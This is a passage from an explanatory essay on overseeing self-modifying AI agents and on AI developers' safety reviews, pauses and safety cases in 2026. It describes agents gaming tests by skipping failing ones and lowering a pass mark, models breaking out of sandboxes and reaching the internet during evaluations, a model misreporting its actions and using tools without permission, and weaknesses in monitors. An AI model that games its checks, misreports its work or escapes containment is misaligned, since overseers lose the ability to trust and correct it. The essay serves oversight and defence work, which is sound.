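The researchers derived the weights and a threshold of 0.44 from a small set of answers that people had labelled as drifted or not. The loop stops after 20 cycles, or earlier if the index passes the threshold, quality levels off, the answer breaks all of its explicit rules, or the risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high.

The experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 189 tasks split equally between programming, mathematics and truthful answering.

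| Task | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average GDI | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Quality rose in all three areas while average drift stayed below the threshold. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that their safeguards preserve alignment during self-improvement. But they didn't run the same loop without the safeguards and say only that an unmonitored loop "would likely" drift more, so the results can't show that the monitoring prevented anything.

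The index also measures change, whether good or bad. Correcting a wrong answer raises it, and so does doubling an answer's length. A complete change of subject may raise it only slightly, because two unrelated texts typically have a meaning distance of about 0.5, which adds only $0.38 \times 0.5 = 0.19$.

The truthfulness results show why a drift score can't replace explicit rules. The average GDI was well under 0.44, yet the rule checks recorded 170 violations, 91 of them fabrications. The paper also gives inconsistent figures. It reports that 173 of 189 tasks (91.5%) settled on a stable answer, but elsewhere gives the share as 27.5%. It puts the number of calibration tasks at six in one place and 18 in another. Sahoo and colleagues call the method necessary but insufficient, partly because it can't reveal faults the starting model already had.

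Narayanan and Nagaraj's monitor uses an agent's written reasoning instead. It averages the embeddings of reasoning records from validation, and its score is the distance between that average and the average for the latest 100 runs. If the score is slightly over the threshold, the monitor sends a sample of recent reasoning to a person while the agent keeps working. If the score is more than 1.5 times the threshold, or stays over the threshold for too long, the monitor takes the agent offline.

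A common shortcut for setting the alarm threshold is to split the validation records in half and measure the difference between the halves. With 500 records, each half has 250, and an average of 250 runs varies less than an average of 100, so the threshold is too tight for monitoring 100 runs at a time. In the simulation, this shortcut raised false alarms for about 90% of healthy agents in the riskiest tier, instead of the intended 5%. Matching the sample sizes fixed the problem. Even a well-calibrated monitor can check only the reasoning that a model writes down, which may not reflect how it reached its answer.

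Both monitors would probably miss the lowered pass mark, because the payments agent's code and reasoning could look much the same afterwards. A record of edits is therefore still needed alongside drift scores.

### Why compare with the approved baseline?

Bhayani, an engineer at the payments company Razorpay, advises developers to compare every edit with the original specification as well as the previous version. Both drift scores similarly measure change from a fixed starting point.

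Suppose an agent makes 20 edits, and each preserves 98% of the specified behaviour that was left. If the losses compound, the total loss is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

After 20 edits, about a third of the specified behaviour has gone, though no single edit removed more than 2%. A reviewer who allows a 5% loss would accept all 20 edits if they compared each version with the previous one, but would reject the third if they compared it with the approved baseline, because the total loss would then be 5.9%.

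Real losses may not compound like this. If all 20 edits damaged the same 2% of behaviour, the total loss would still be 2%, and a later edit might repair damage from an earlier one. A comparison with the baseline measures the total loss in either case. A comparison with the previous version is still useful for helping to identify which edit caused a loss.

If the reviewer measures the total change, an agent or a hurried developer also can't avoid review by splitting a large change into pieces that each stay under the threshold. But the pieces may be in different parts of the agent, so the reviewer has to test the whole agent. Gong and colleagues consider it an open problem whether updates that pass separately remain safe together.

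The two changes in the payments example show how such effects add up. If the library has 200 tests and the pass mark is 98%, at most four can fail. If the saved skill skips ten unreliable tests and the pass mark falls to 95%, up to nine of the remaining 190 can fail. A fix could then count as done with 19 tests failing or not run.

A baseline that is reset after each approval can drift. If reviewers accept a 4% loss ten times, about a third of the original behaviour is gone. Developers should therefore keep the first approved version and its tests, and record which later departures from it they intended.

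### Limits on what the agent may edit

Some changes need no review at run time because the agent can't make them. Gong and colleagues call these limits modification boundaries. In their example, a coding agent may propose new skills but can't modify the security tests or expand its own permissions. They add a boundary on information so that untrusted material, such as a web page, doesn't become a lasting instruction without a check on its source. Bhayani keeps the goal and constraints in a fixed core and lets the agent change the examples and phrasing.

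The limit has to be in software that the agent can't override. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, Claude reads instruction files as context, with no guarantee that it will follow them. The program enforces rules in the settings whatever Claude decides, and users can add scripts that block particular actions. An instruction never to change the pass mark would help, but making the settings file read-only would be much stronger.

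A strict boundary could block useful improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained most of its ability by editing its own harness, which such a boundary would have prevented. A boundary can instead restrict only the changes an agent may apply and let it propose any change. The payments agent could then write a note arguing for lowering the pass mark from 98% to 95%, but the mark would stay at 98% until someone agreed.

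### Testing a candidate before it takes effect

Gong and colleagues recommend testing a proposed update separately from the live agent. The developer can apply it to an isolated copy, or run that copy on real tasks without using its output. Passing these tests provides evidence for a decision but doesn't authorise the update by itself.

The choice of tests matters because an update nearly always looks good on the task that produced it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) argues that improvement on that task is an unreliable reason to save a lesson, since many apparently useful lessons contain unsafe shortcuts or apply too broadly. The skill from round 6 is an extreme case, because it makes the test suite pass more often by skipping the tests that fail.

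A better test uses tasks that played no part in creating the update. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving the same held-out tasks to the updated agent and a frozen copy under matched conditions. It also warns against using related tests to write an update, select it and report its success, because an agent that has adapted to the tests can appear to have improved in general. The survey finds that most evaluations still focus on individual task outcomes, which can't show whether a saved change helps later.

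Some systems check the text of an update instead of running it. In the system described in *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026), one language model edits a skill and another compares the old and new versions. The reviewing model gives two scores from 0 to 1, including one for whether the new version keeps the old one's useful rules. If either score is below 0.5, the system rejects the edit, keeps a record of it and leaves the original skill unchanged. This should stop an edit that deletes an important warning. But the reviewing model compares each new version only with the existing one, so a series of slightly weaker versions could pass. Because the check doesn't run the skill, it could also accept one that reads well but works badly.

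#### What an independent audit caught

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the few measurements of an audit inside a self-updating system. The agents in this system write small programs that check other agents' actions for danger. They save these programs in a library, then reuse and combine them later. A separate auditing agent examines each program before it is used, and unsafe ones go back for repair.

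With DeepSeek and GPT-4o as the underlying models, more than 20% of these safety programs themselves contained a security weakness on average, and the share reached 50% in one area. The audit reduced the share from 44.78% to 8.20% for programming tasks with DeepSeek, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for finance tasks with GPT-4o.

This is good evidence that a second look helps with ordinary coding flaws, but a language model also judged which programs were unsafe, using ten standard categories of weakness. Any flaw that both the auditor and the judge missed would count as a success. The audit covered security weaknesses, and a skill that skips tests could be a bad idea without having any.

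### Who should approve the change?

Gong and colleagues would separate the power to approve a lasting update from the power to propose one. The separation must be strictest for changes to the evaluator or the update procedure, which need approval from an authority that the proposed change can't modify or replace. Otherwise an agent could propose a weaker evaluator and let that evaluator approve its next proposal.

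A separate approver may still share the agent's blind spots. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful changes will together miss 1% if their errors are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. Using a different model doesn't guarantee unrelated errors, so combining different kinds of evidence is safer, such as test results, a model's reading of the change, and the judgment of a person who knows what the agent is for. Where possible, the developer should measure how much the reviewers' errors overlap by giving them all the same set of known bad changes.

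People can also start approving changes out of habit. Users already accept more than 90% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and reviewers could come to approve structural changes just as routinely. The best protection is to keep the approval queue short. Gong and colleagues want safeguards to increase with how widely an update applies, how long it lasts and how far its effects can spread, so a skill that formats dates wouldn't need the same review as a new pass mark. Each request should also include the test results and the difference from the baseline, which a bare prompt doesn't show. A company could occasionally plant a bad change, as Anthropic did with its testers, to check whether reviewers are still reading. Researchers have yet to show that these measures keep people attentive to structural changes.

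#### How much speed does review cost?

Review slows an agent's learning. Zhou and colleagues describe a trade-off in when to adopt a change. An agent that adopts it early can use fresh feedback but may rely on incomplete evidence. Waiting allows broader tests but delays the benefit, so an agent that writes a tool in the middle of a task gains little if the tool is approved the next morning.

The agent can avoid much of the delay if it may use a new tool for the current task, within its existing permissions, but loses it when the task ends unless a reviewer approves keeping it. The tool could still do harm before the review, so the usual checks on actions would have to cover it. Changes to permissions or the evaluator would have to wait for review, because lowering the evaluator's pass mark for even one night would affect every fix accepted that night. The agent can usually leave the fix that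 needs the change unfinished and move to another bug, so the wait needn't stop the whole loop.

### Approval before or after saving: Gemini CLI and Claude Code

The coding agent Gemini CLI has an experimental feature that holds proposed memories and skills until the user approves them. Claude Code, another coding agent, saves memories as it works and lets the user inspect them afterwards.

Google's *Auto Memory* documentation, as of August 2026, describes a background agent that reads transcripts of past sessions, but only those that have been idle for at least three hours and contain at least ten user messages. It drafts new or revised skills and changes to memory files, then puts the drafts in an inbox, where the user can read each one and apply or discard it. The agent can't directly edit active memory files, settings, credentials or the project's instruction file. By default, it proposes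 nothing unless the evidence is strong, which should help keep the inbox short.

The inbox doesn't cover everything Gemini CLI remembers, because the agent can still edit a memory file directly when a user explicitly tells it to remember something. Skills, however, get a second check. Google's *Agent Skills* says Gemini CLI asks for consent when the agent activates a skill, and shows the skill's name, its purpose and the directory it will be able to access.

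In Claude Code, memory is on by default in local sessions, according to Anthropic's documentation from late October 2026. During the session, Claude decides what will be useful later, such as a correction from the user or a project deadline, and saves it in plain-text notes. The program displays a message such as "Saved 2 memories". Users can read, edit or delete the notes at any time, or turn memory off.

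| | Gemini CLI | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | Off | On in local sessions |
| When the agent drafts a memory | After a session, in the background | During the session |
| When it becomes active | After the user approves it | Once Claude saves it |
| What the user can do | Apply or discard it in an inbox | Read, edit or delete the file |

Gemini CLI's design is closer to separate review, because a bad lesson has no effect until someone accepts it. In Claude Code, a bad note can influence later sessions before anyone reads it, and in an overnight loop nobody may be there to see the message. But useful lessons also wait in Gemini CLI's inbox until someone reads them, and the inbox doesn't protect a user who approves everything. Neither company reports in its documentation how often people catch a harmful memory.

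Claude Code's storage also makes memories harder to trace. The program deletes session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files, so a later reviewer may be unable to check whether the conversation behind a memory justified it. The files are normally stored on the user's machine, outside the project's repository, so a colleague reviewing the code wouldn't see them. A team that relies on these memories should keep its own versioned copy.

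Fewer people can now use the Gemini feature. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* says Gemini CLI stopped serving individual, AI Pro and AI Ultra accounts on 18 June 2026. Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026) says Gemini CLI remains available through paid API keys.

### Releasing a change in stages

An approved change can still fail in ways that the tests missed, so a developer may first give it only part of the work. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic updated Claude Research, which sends several agents to search for information in parallel. Because an update could reach agents halfway through a long task, Anthropic ran the old and new versions side by side and gradually moved traffic to the new one.

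Anthropic used this arrangement to avoid interrupting work, and its account doesn't measure whether the arrangement caught harmful changes. But it also lets a developer compare two versions on current tasks and return quickly to the old one.

A small trial is likely to miss rare failures. If a new version fails seriously in 1% of tasks, a trial on 50 tasks has only a 39% chance of showing even one failure:

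$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

It takes about 300 tasks to raise that chance to 95%. The developer also needs a way to recognise the failure. If the test suite had a lower pass mark, more fixes would count as completed and the trial would look successful.

### Rolling back and repairing the damage

Bhayani advises storing every edit as a separate version so that the developer can return to any earlier one. Storing versions is necessary, but restoring one file may not be enough. In Tallam's experiment, 68% of a shift in the agent's behaviour remained after he restored its instructions, because its memories were still in place.

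Undoing a change can also become harder with time. Suppose an agent replaces a settings file, and its undo instructions restore the old copy. They work a minute later, but after a week they would erase everything added since. *EvoUndo* (Sah, 2026) tested for this problem across 600 tasks in which models modified their own prompts, tools or harnesses. In 197 cases, the change improved the agent's abilities but failed a check on whether it could be undone safely from other states.

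Conventional repair methods fixed none of the 197 cases while the undo instructions stayed in their original format. A more expressive format allowed recovery in 133 of 143 cases (93%) on the main model, even in a setup where extra diagnostic information had lowered the success rate. These results come from one researcher's own framework, so they don't show how often rollback fails in commercial products, but they support writing the undo instructions before accepting a change and testing them on a later state of the agent.

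The bad update may also have shaped other skills, workflows or models. Gong and colleagues recommend using the change record to find everything that may derive from the update, then quarantining or retesting those items. The record should distinguish items that passed a test from untested ones. The record shows only where the fault could have spread, so the developer has to test each item to find out whether it did.

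Narayanan and Nagaraj use a stricter rule for agents that depend on one another. When one fails validation, their system blocks every agent downstream of it, however distant. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running. The system blocked those six because they were downstream, so the result doesn't show that all of them were faulty. Blocking everything downstream is safer at first, but it removes sound work until someone retests it.

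After the repair, the agent should resume learning while the developer watches for the same fault. Gong and colleagues point out that a good safety score right after a rollback may only mean that the current tests miss remaining problems. They also note that restoring software doesn't reverse its effects in the physical world. Likewise, correcting a refund program doesn't recover payments already sent.

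### The saved skill and the pass mark, step by step

Suppose the payments company sets up these controls before the agent works overnight. It stores an approved baseline with hashes of the instructions, skills, permissions, tests and settings file. The agent can write to the source code and to a folder for proposed skills, but the active skills and the settings file are read-only.

In round 6, the agent finds tests that pass on one run and fail on the next, and drafts a skill that skips them. The harness records the draft and the test runs that led to it. The agent moves to another bug, because a skill that affects testing needs approval before it can be used.

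The next morning, the company runs two copies of the agent, one with the skill and one without, on bugs neither has seen. One bug occasionally charges a card twice when the payment service responds slowly. A test for it fails only some of the time, so the copy with the skill skips the test and reports the bug as fixed. The engineer rejects the skill. A safer version would run an unreliable test several times and report every failure. The engineer could release that version on a few repositories first.

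In round 9, the agent tries to lower the pass mark, but the write fails. It files a proposal instead, and its fix remains unfinished. The person responsible for the test suite reviews the proposal and makes the decision, not the agent or an evaluator that uses the new mark. The reviewer compares the proposal with the approved 98% and keeps that mark, because the only reason given for the change is that one fix fell short.

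Suppose the company had none of these controls and discovered both changes after four nights. Restoring the settings file and deleting the skill would take a minute. The engineer would then have to find every fix accepted since round 6, run the full test suite on each at the original pass mark, and retest any memory or skill based on those fixes. If the double-charge bug had reached customers, the company would also have to refund them.

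The unreliable tests would still be there the following night, and the agent might propose skipping them again, so someone should repair them before restarting the loop.

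## When do AI developers review a changed model as a new one?

AI companies run a much larger loop, in which they train a model, test it and use it to help build the next one. They have to decide which changes to a model need a new safety assessment and which the last one still covers.

The decision has become pressing because models now do much of the development work. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. It counts work that Claude leads under human supervision, a level Anthropic calls AL4. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. The ratings may overstate Claude's contribution, and outside experts could test this by rating a sample of the same work.

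When AI does a larger share of the work, the work doesn't speed up by a matching amount. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In September, OpenAI said that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

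A faulty model can affect its successors before its release, for example by writing their training data or grading their answers. A review just before release would come too late to prevent that.

### What triggers a new assessment?

Current policies depend mainly on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three kinds of dangerous capability that the company tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that when a Google DeepMind model reaches an "alert threshold", internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan.

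These levels determine which safeguards a model needs, but a developer also has to decide when to test again. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that developers' policies typically call for tests during training, before release and after release.

OpenAI's first framework was more exact, calling for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Effective compute is a measure of training scale that also counts improvements in algorithms. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred this to Anthropic's wider spacing because the important ability to learn from examples in a prompt had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. A model's risk might therefore change within a threefold increase, between two of Anthropic's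 scheduled tests.

Even closely spaced compute triggers would miss a new tool or a better harness, just as the EU's compute threshold for modified models does. OpenAI's rules from 2026 cover more kinds of change:

- **Further training:** OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.
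- **Tools:** OpenAI monitors all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more capable Astra, it monitors all other tool use as well.
- **Wider internal use:** a model needs a safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to practical work by employees, and another before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

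Review before internal use is particularly valuable because employees can give a model access to the internet, the company's code and its internal systems, but this review is mostly voluntary. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California and EU law. The framework applies to models the company has released, and covers internal use only in some cases where a model might get around oversight.

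### From fixed intervals to risk reports

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to repeat its tests every three months and leave a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin for further growth in a model's scale. A year later, the company admitted that its latest tests had been three days late and that those in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), its methods couldn't predict the buffer with confidence. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. The late tests did little harm, but the buffer couldn't serve as a warning if the company couldn't measure it.

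Capability thresholds also became harder to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold in its policy, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it found this increasingly difficult to rule out, and the assessment more subjective than it would have liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was a sensible response to an unclear threshold, because the review didn't require proof that the model had crossed it.

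Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The February version centres on Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models, and on published roadmaps of safety goals. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. A May revision refined the rules for updating an individual model's assessment between regular reports.

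A report on all models can cover risks that build up across several releases, and outside reviewers can challenge its reasoning. But outsiders have fewer commitments to hold the company to. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model's release only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the required safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment was complete. Semafor reported at the time of the rewrite that it also dropped a pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

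The research centre GovAI argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. GovAI adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic implements the changes and how other companies react. A critic in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees describing the earlier policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. GovAI's argument is convincing for the 6x buffer, which Anthropic couldn't measure, but weaker for the pledge to pause, which Anthropic could have kept by giving up some of its competitive position.

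The one numerical threshold Anthropic still uses is whether AI has doubled the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared with the average pace from 2018 to 2024. The R&D Automation Index doesn't measure this, because Claude could lead more projects without speeding up progress.

#### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide numerical thresholds. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building models beyond each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would focus on whether the developer can reliably monitor the model's behaviour.

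OpenAI would partly base the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. A lower number means better predictions.

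Perplexity measures progress continuously, but it has serious weaknesses as a trigger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A harness change like the one that raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score wouldn't affect perplexity, so the other evaluations OpenAI wants to use alongside it would have to detect such changes.

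### What stopped training in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

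#### The two-week pause and the largest run

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in RL training for its latest models intended for release. During the pause, OpenAI tested its research environments for weaknesses and expanded its monitoring. It also began to isolate the systems that run model-written code and to cut riskier work off from the internet.

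In the new monitoring, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which read the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't determine within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

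OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it ran smaller training jobs to assess the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence that the model was aligned, meaning that it behaved as intended and accepted human oversight. The large run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements for the training environment were in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) does not give a score that the model had to reach before the restart.

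The results for Astra itself are encouraging. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never tried. But the runs on hold were for future versions of Astra, and a good result for one version may not apply to the next.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership, which is also responsible for releasing models, accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

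#### The 11-day pause

On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and query a public chatbot. The August safeguards, which had been in place only briefly, did not prevent this. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

Before resuming frontier model training after an 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said the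 agents had found no route they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

This was a stronger test than the replay OpenAI used for its long-running model earlier in the year, because the agents could find new faults as well as repeat old ones. By November OpenAI's policy was to train frontier models without live internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI had also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

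#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The company told the Wall Street Journal that the cancellation was separate from the training pause. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the newspaper's report in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

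The model was numbered like a minor update, so it might have escaped review under a rule that covered only major releases. OpenAI found the problem by comparing the model with the version it had already accepted. OpenAI planned to train the same base model further with RL for later versions of GPT-6, which will need the same comparison.

#### Anthropic's pauses

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In August it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It has since delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks for new advanced models. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said it made that decision independently of any security incidents.

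Most of these pauses followed an incident or a worrying test result. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety reports before he left, argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI's approach is reactive and that the company needs the redundancy and slow planning of nuclear plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The cancelled release is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI's own tests found the problem before the public could use the model.

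### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases are used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they require the developer to explain why its evidence is sufficient. Because the argument is specific to a context, a developer may need a new safety case before giving the model more access.

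On 28 September, while its training was still on hold, OpenAI published guidelines for applying the idea to RL training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. The guidelines ask developers to address three main protections:

- **Alignment:** Developers should remove opportunities to cheat from the training data and penalise attempts to exploit tests. They should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested.
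- **Containment:** Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, using partly trained versions of the new model once a safety analysis permits it.
- **Monitoring:** An alert should reach someone on call, and the system should pause the run if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. Developers should store the agents' transcripts where no one can alter them.

Several senior leaders, including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the leaders responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Developers should also be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so that they can undo its influence, much as one would trace every skill and memory that came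 from an agent's bad update.

The veto improves on a system in which leadership can reject safety advice, but everyone who holds the veto works for the company. Mowshowitz would extend it to the board and technical staff. He also wants developers to treat an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He worries that a list of known risks will miss new ones.

A safety case for training is harder to write than one for a finished product because the model changes during the run, so evidence from an early version may not apply a month later. The case therefore has to explain why the run is safe to start and specify which results would stop it. The guidelines cover only RL training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The earlier paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using safety cases for internal deployment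 decisions too, which would cover the point at which a new model starts helping to build the next one.

### Developer, embedded evaluator or outside auditor?

Developers know their systems best and can act fastest. OpenAI's staff found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, and an outsider without access to the unreleased model would struggle to do the same. The companies also prefer to keep much of the responsibility. In September six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord promising to "self-police". But a developer loses money and time when it delays a model, and it may not know whether its rivals are being equally careful. OpenAI cites the competitive cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

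Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could watch a training run as it happens and see unreleased models, internal tools and incident records, which an auditor who visits once a year might miss.

With such access, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Access alone doesn't give an evaluator the power to block a run or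 insist on a retest. Evaluators may also soften their criticism if the company can end the arrangement.

Mandatory audits, which a 2026 Illinois law requires, address that weakness because a company can't decline one when the timing is inconvenient. They also cover developers that wouldn't volunteer. But it is hard to find auditors with enough expertise and access, and to keep up with models that change between audits. An annual audit might not have coincided with any of OpenAI's pauses in 2026.

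Governments could do the assessments instead of private auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one developer's policy blueprint, argues that government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch, because there are only about five frontier companies. It also argues that the other duties need to be backed by liability for severe harm. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, cites existing civil and criminal liability in arguing against an industry slowdown, though he also says that labs should shut down if their experiments have become unsafe. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts usually act after the harm has happened.

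These arrangements can work together. The developer can test every version, embedded evaluators can examine the training runs, and an outside auditor can check whether both did their jobs. Embedded evaluators can bring the expertise and independence that bank regulators expect of "effective challenge", but they can't force a change unless their objections can stop a run. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could adopt a common rule giving evaluators that power. The body's independence would depend on how much the three companies control it.
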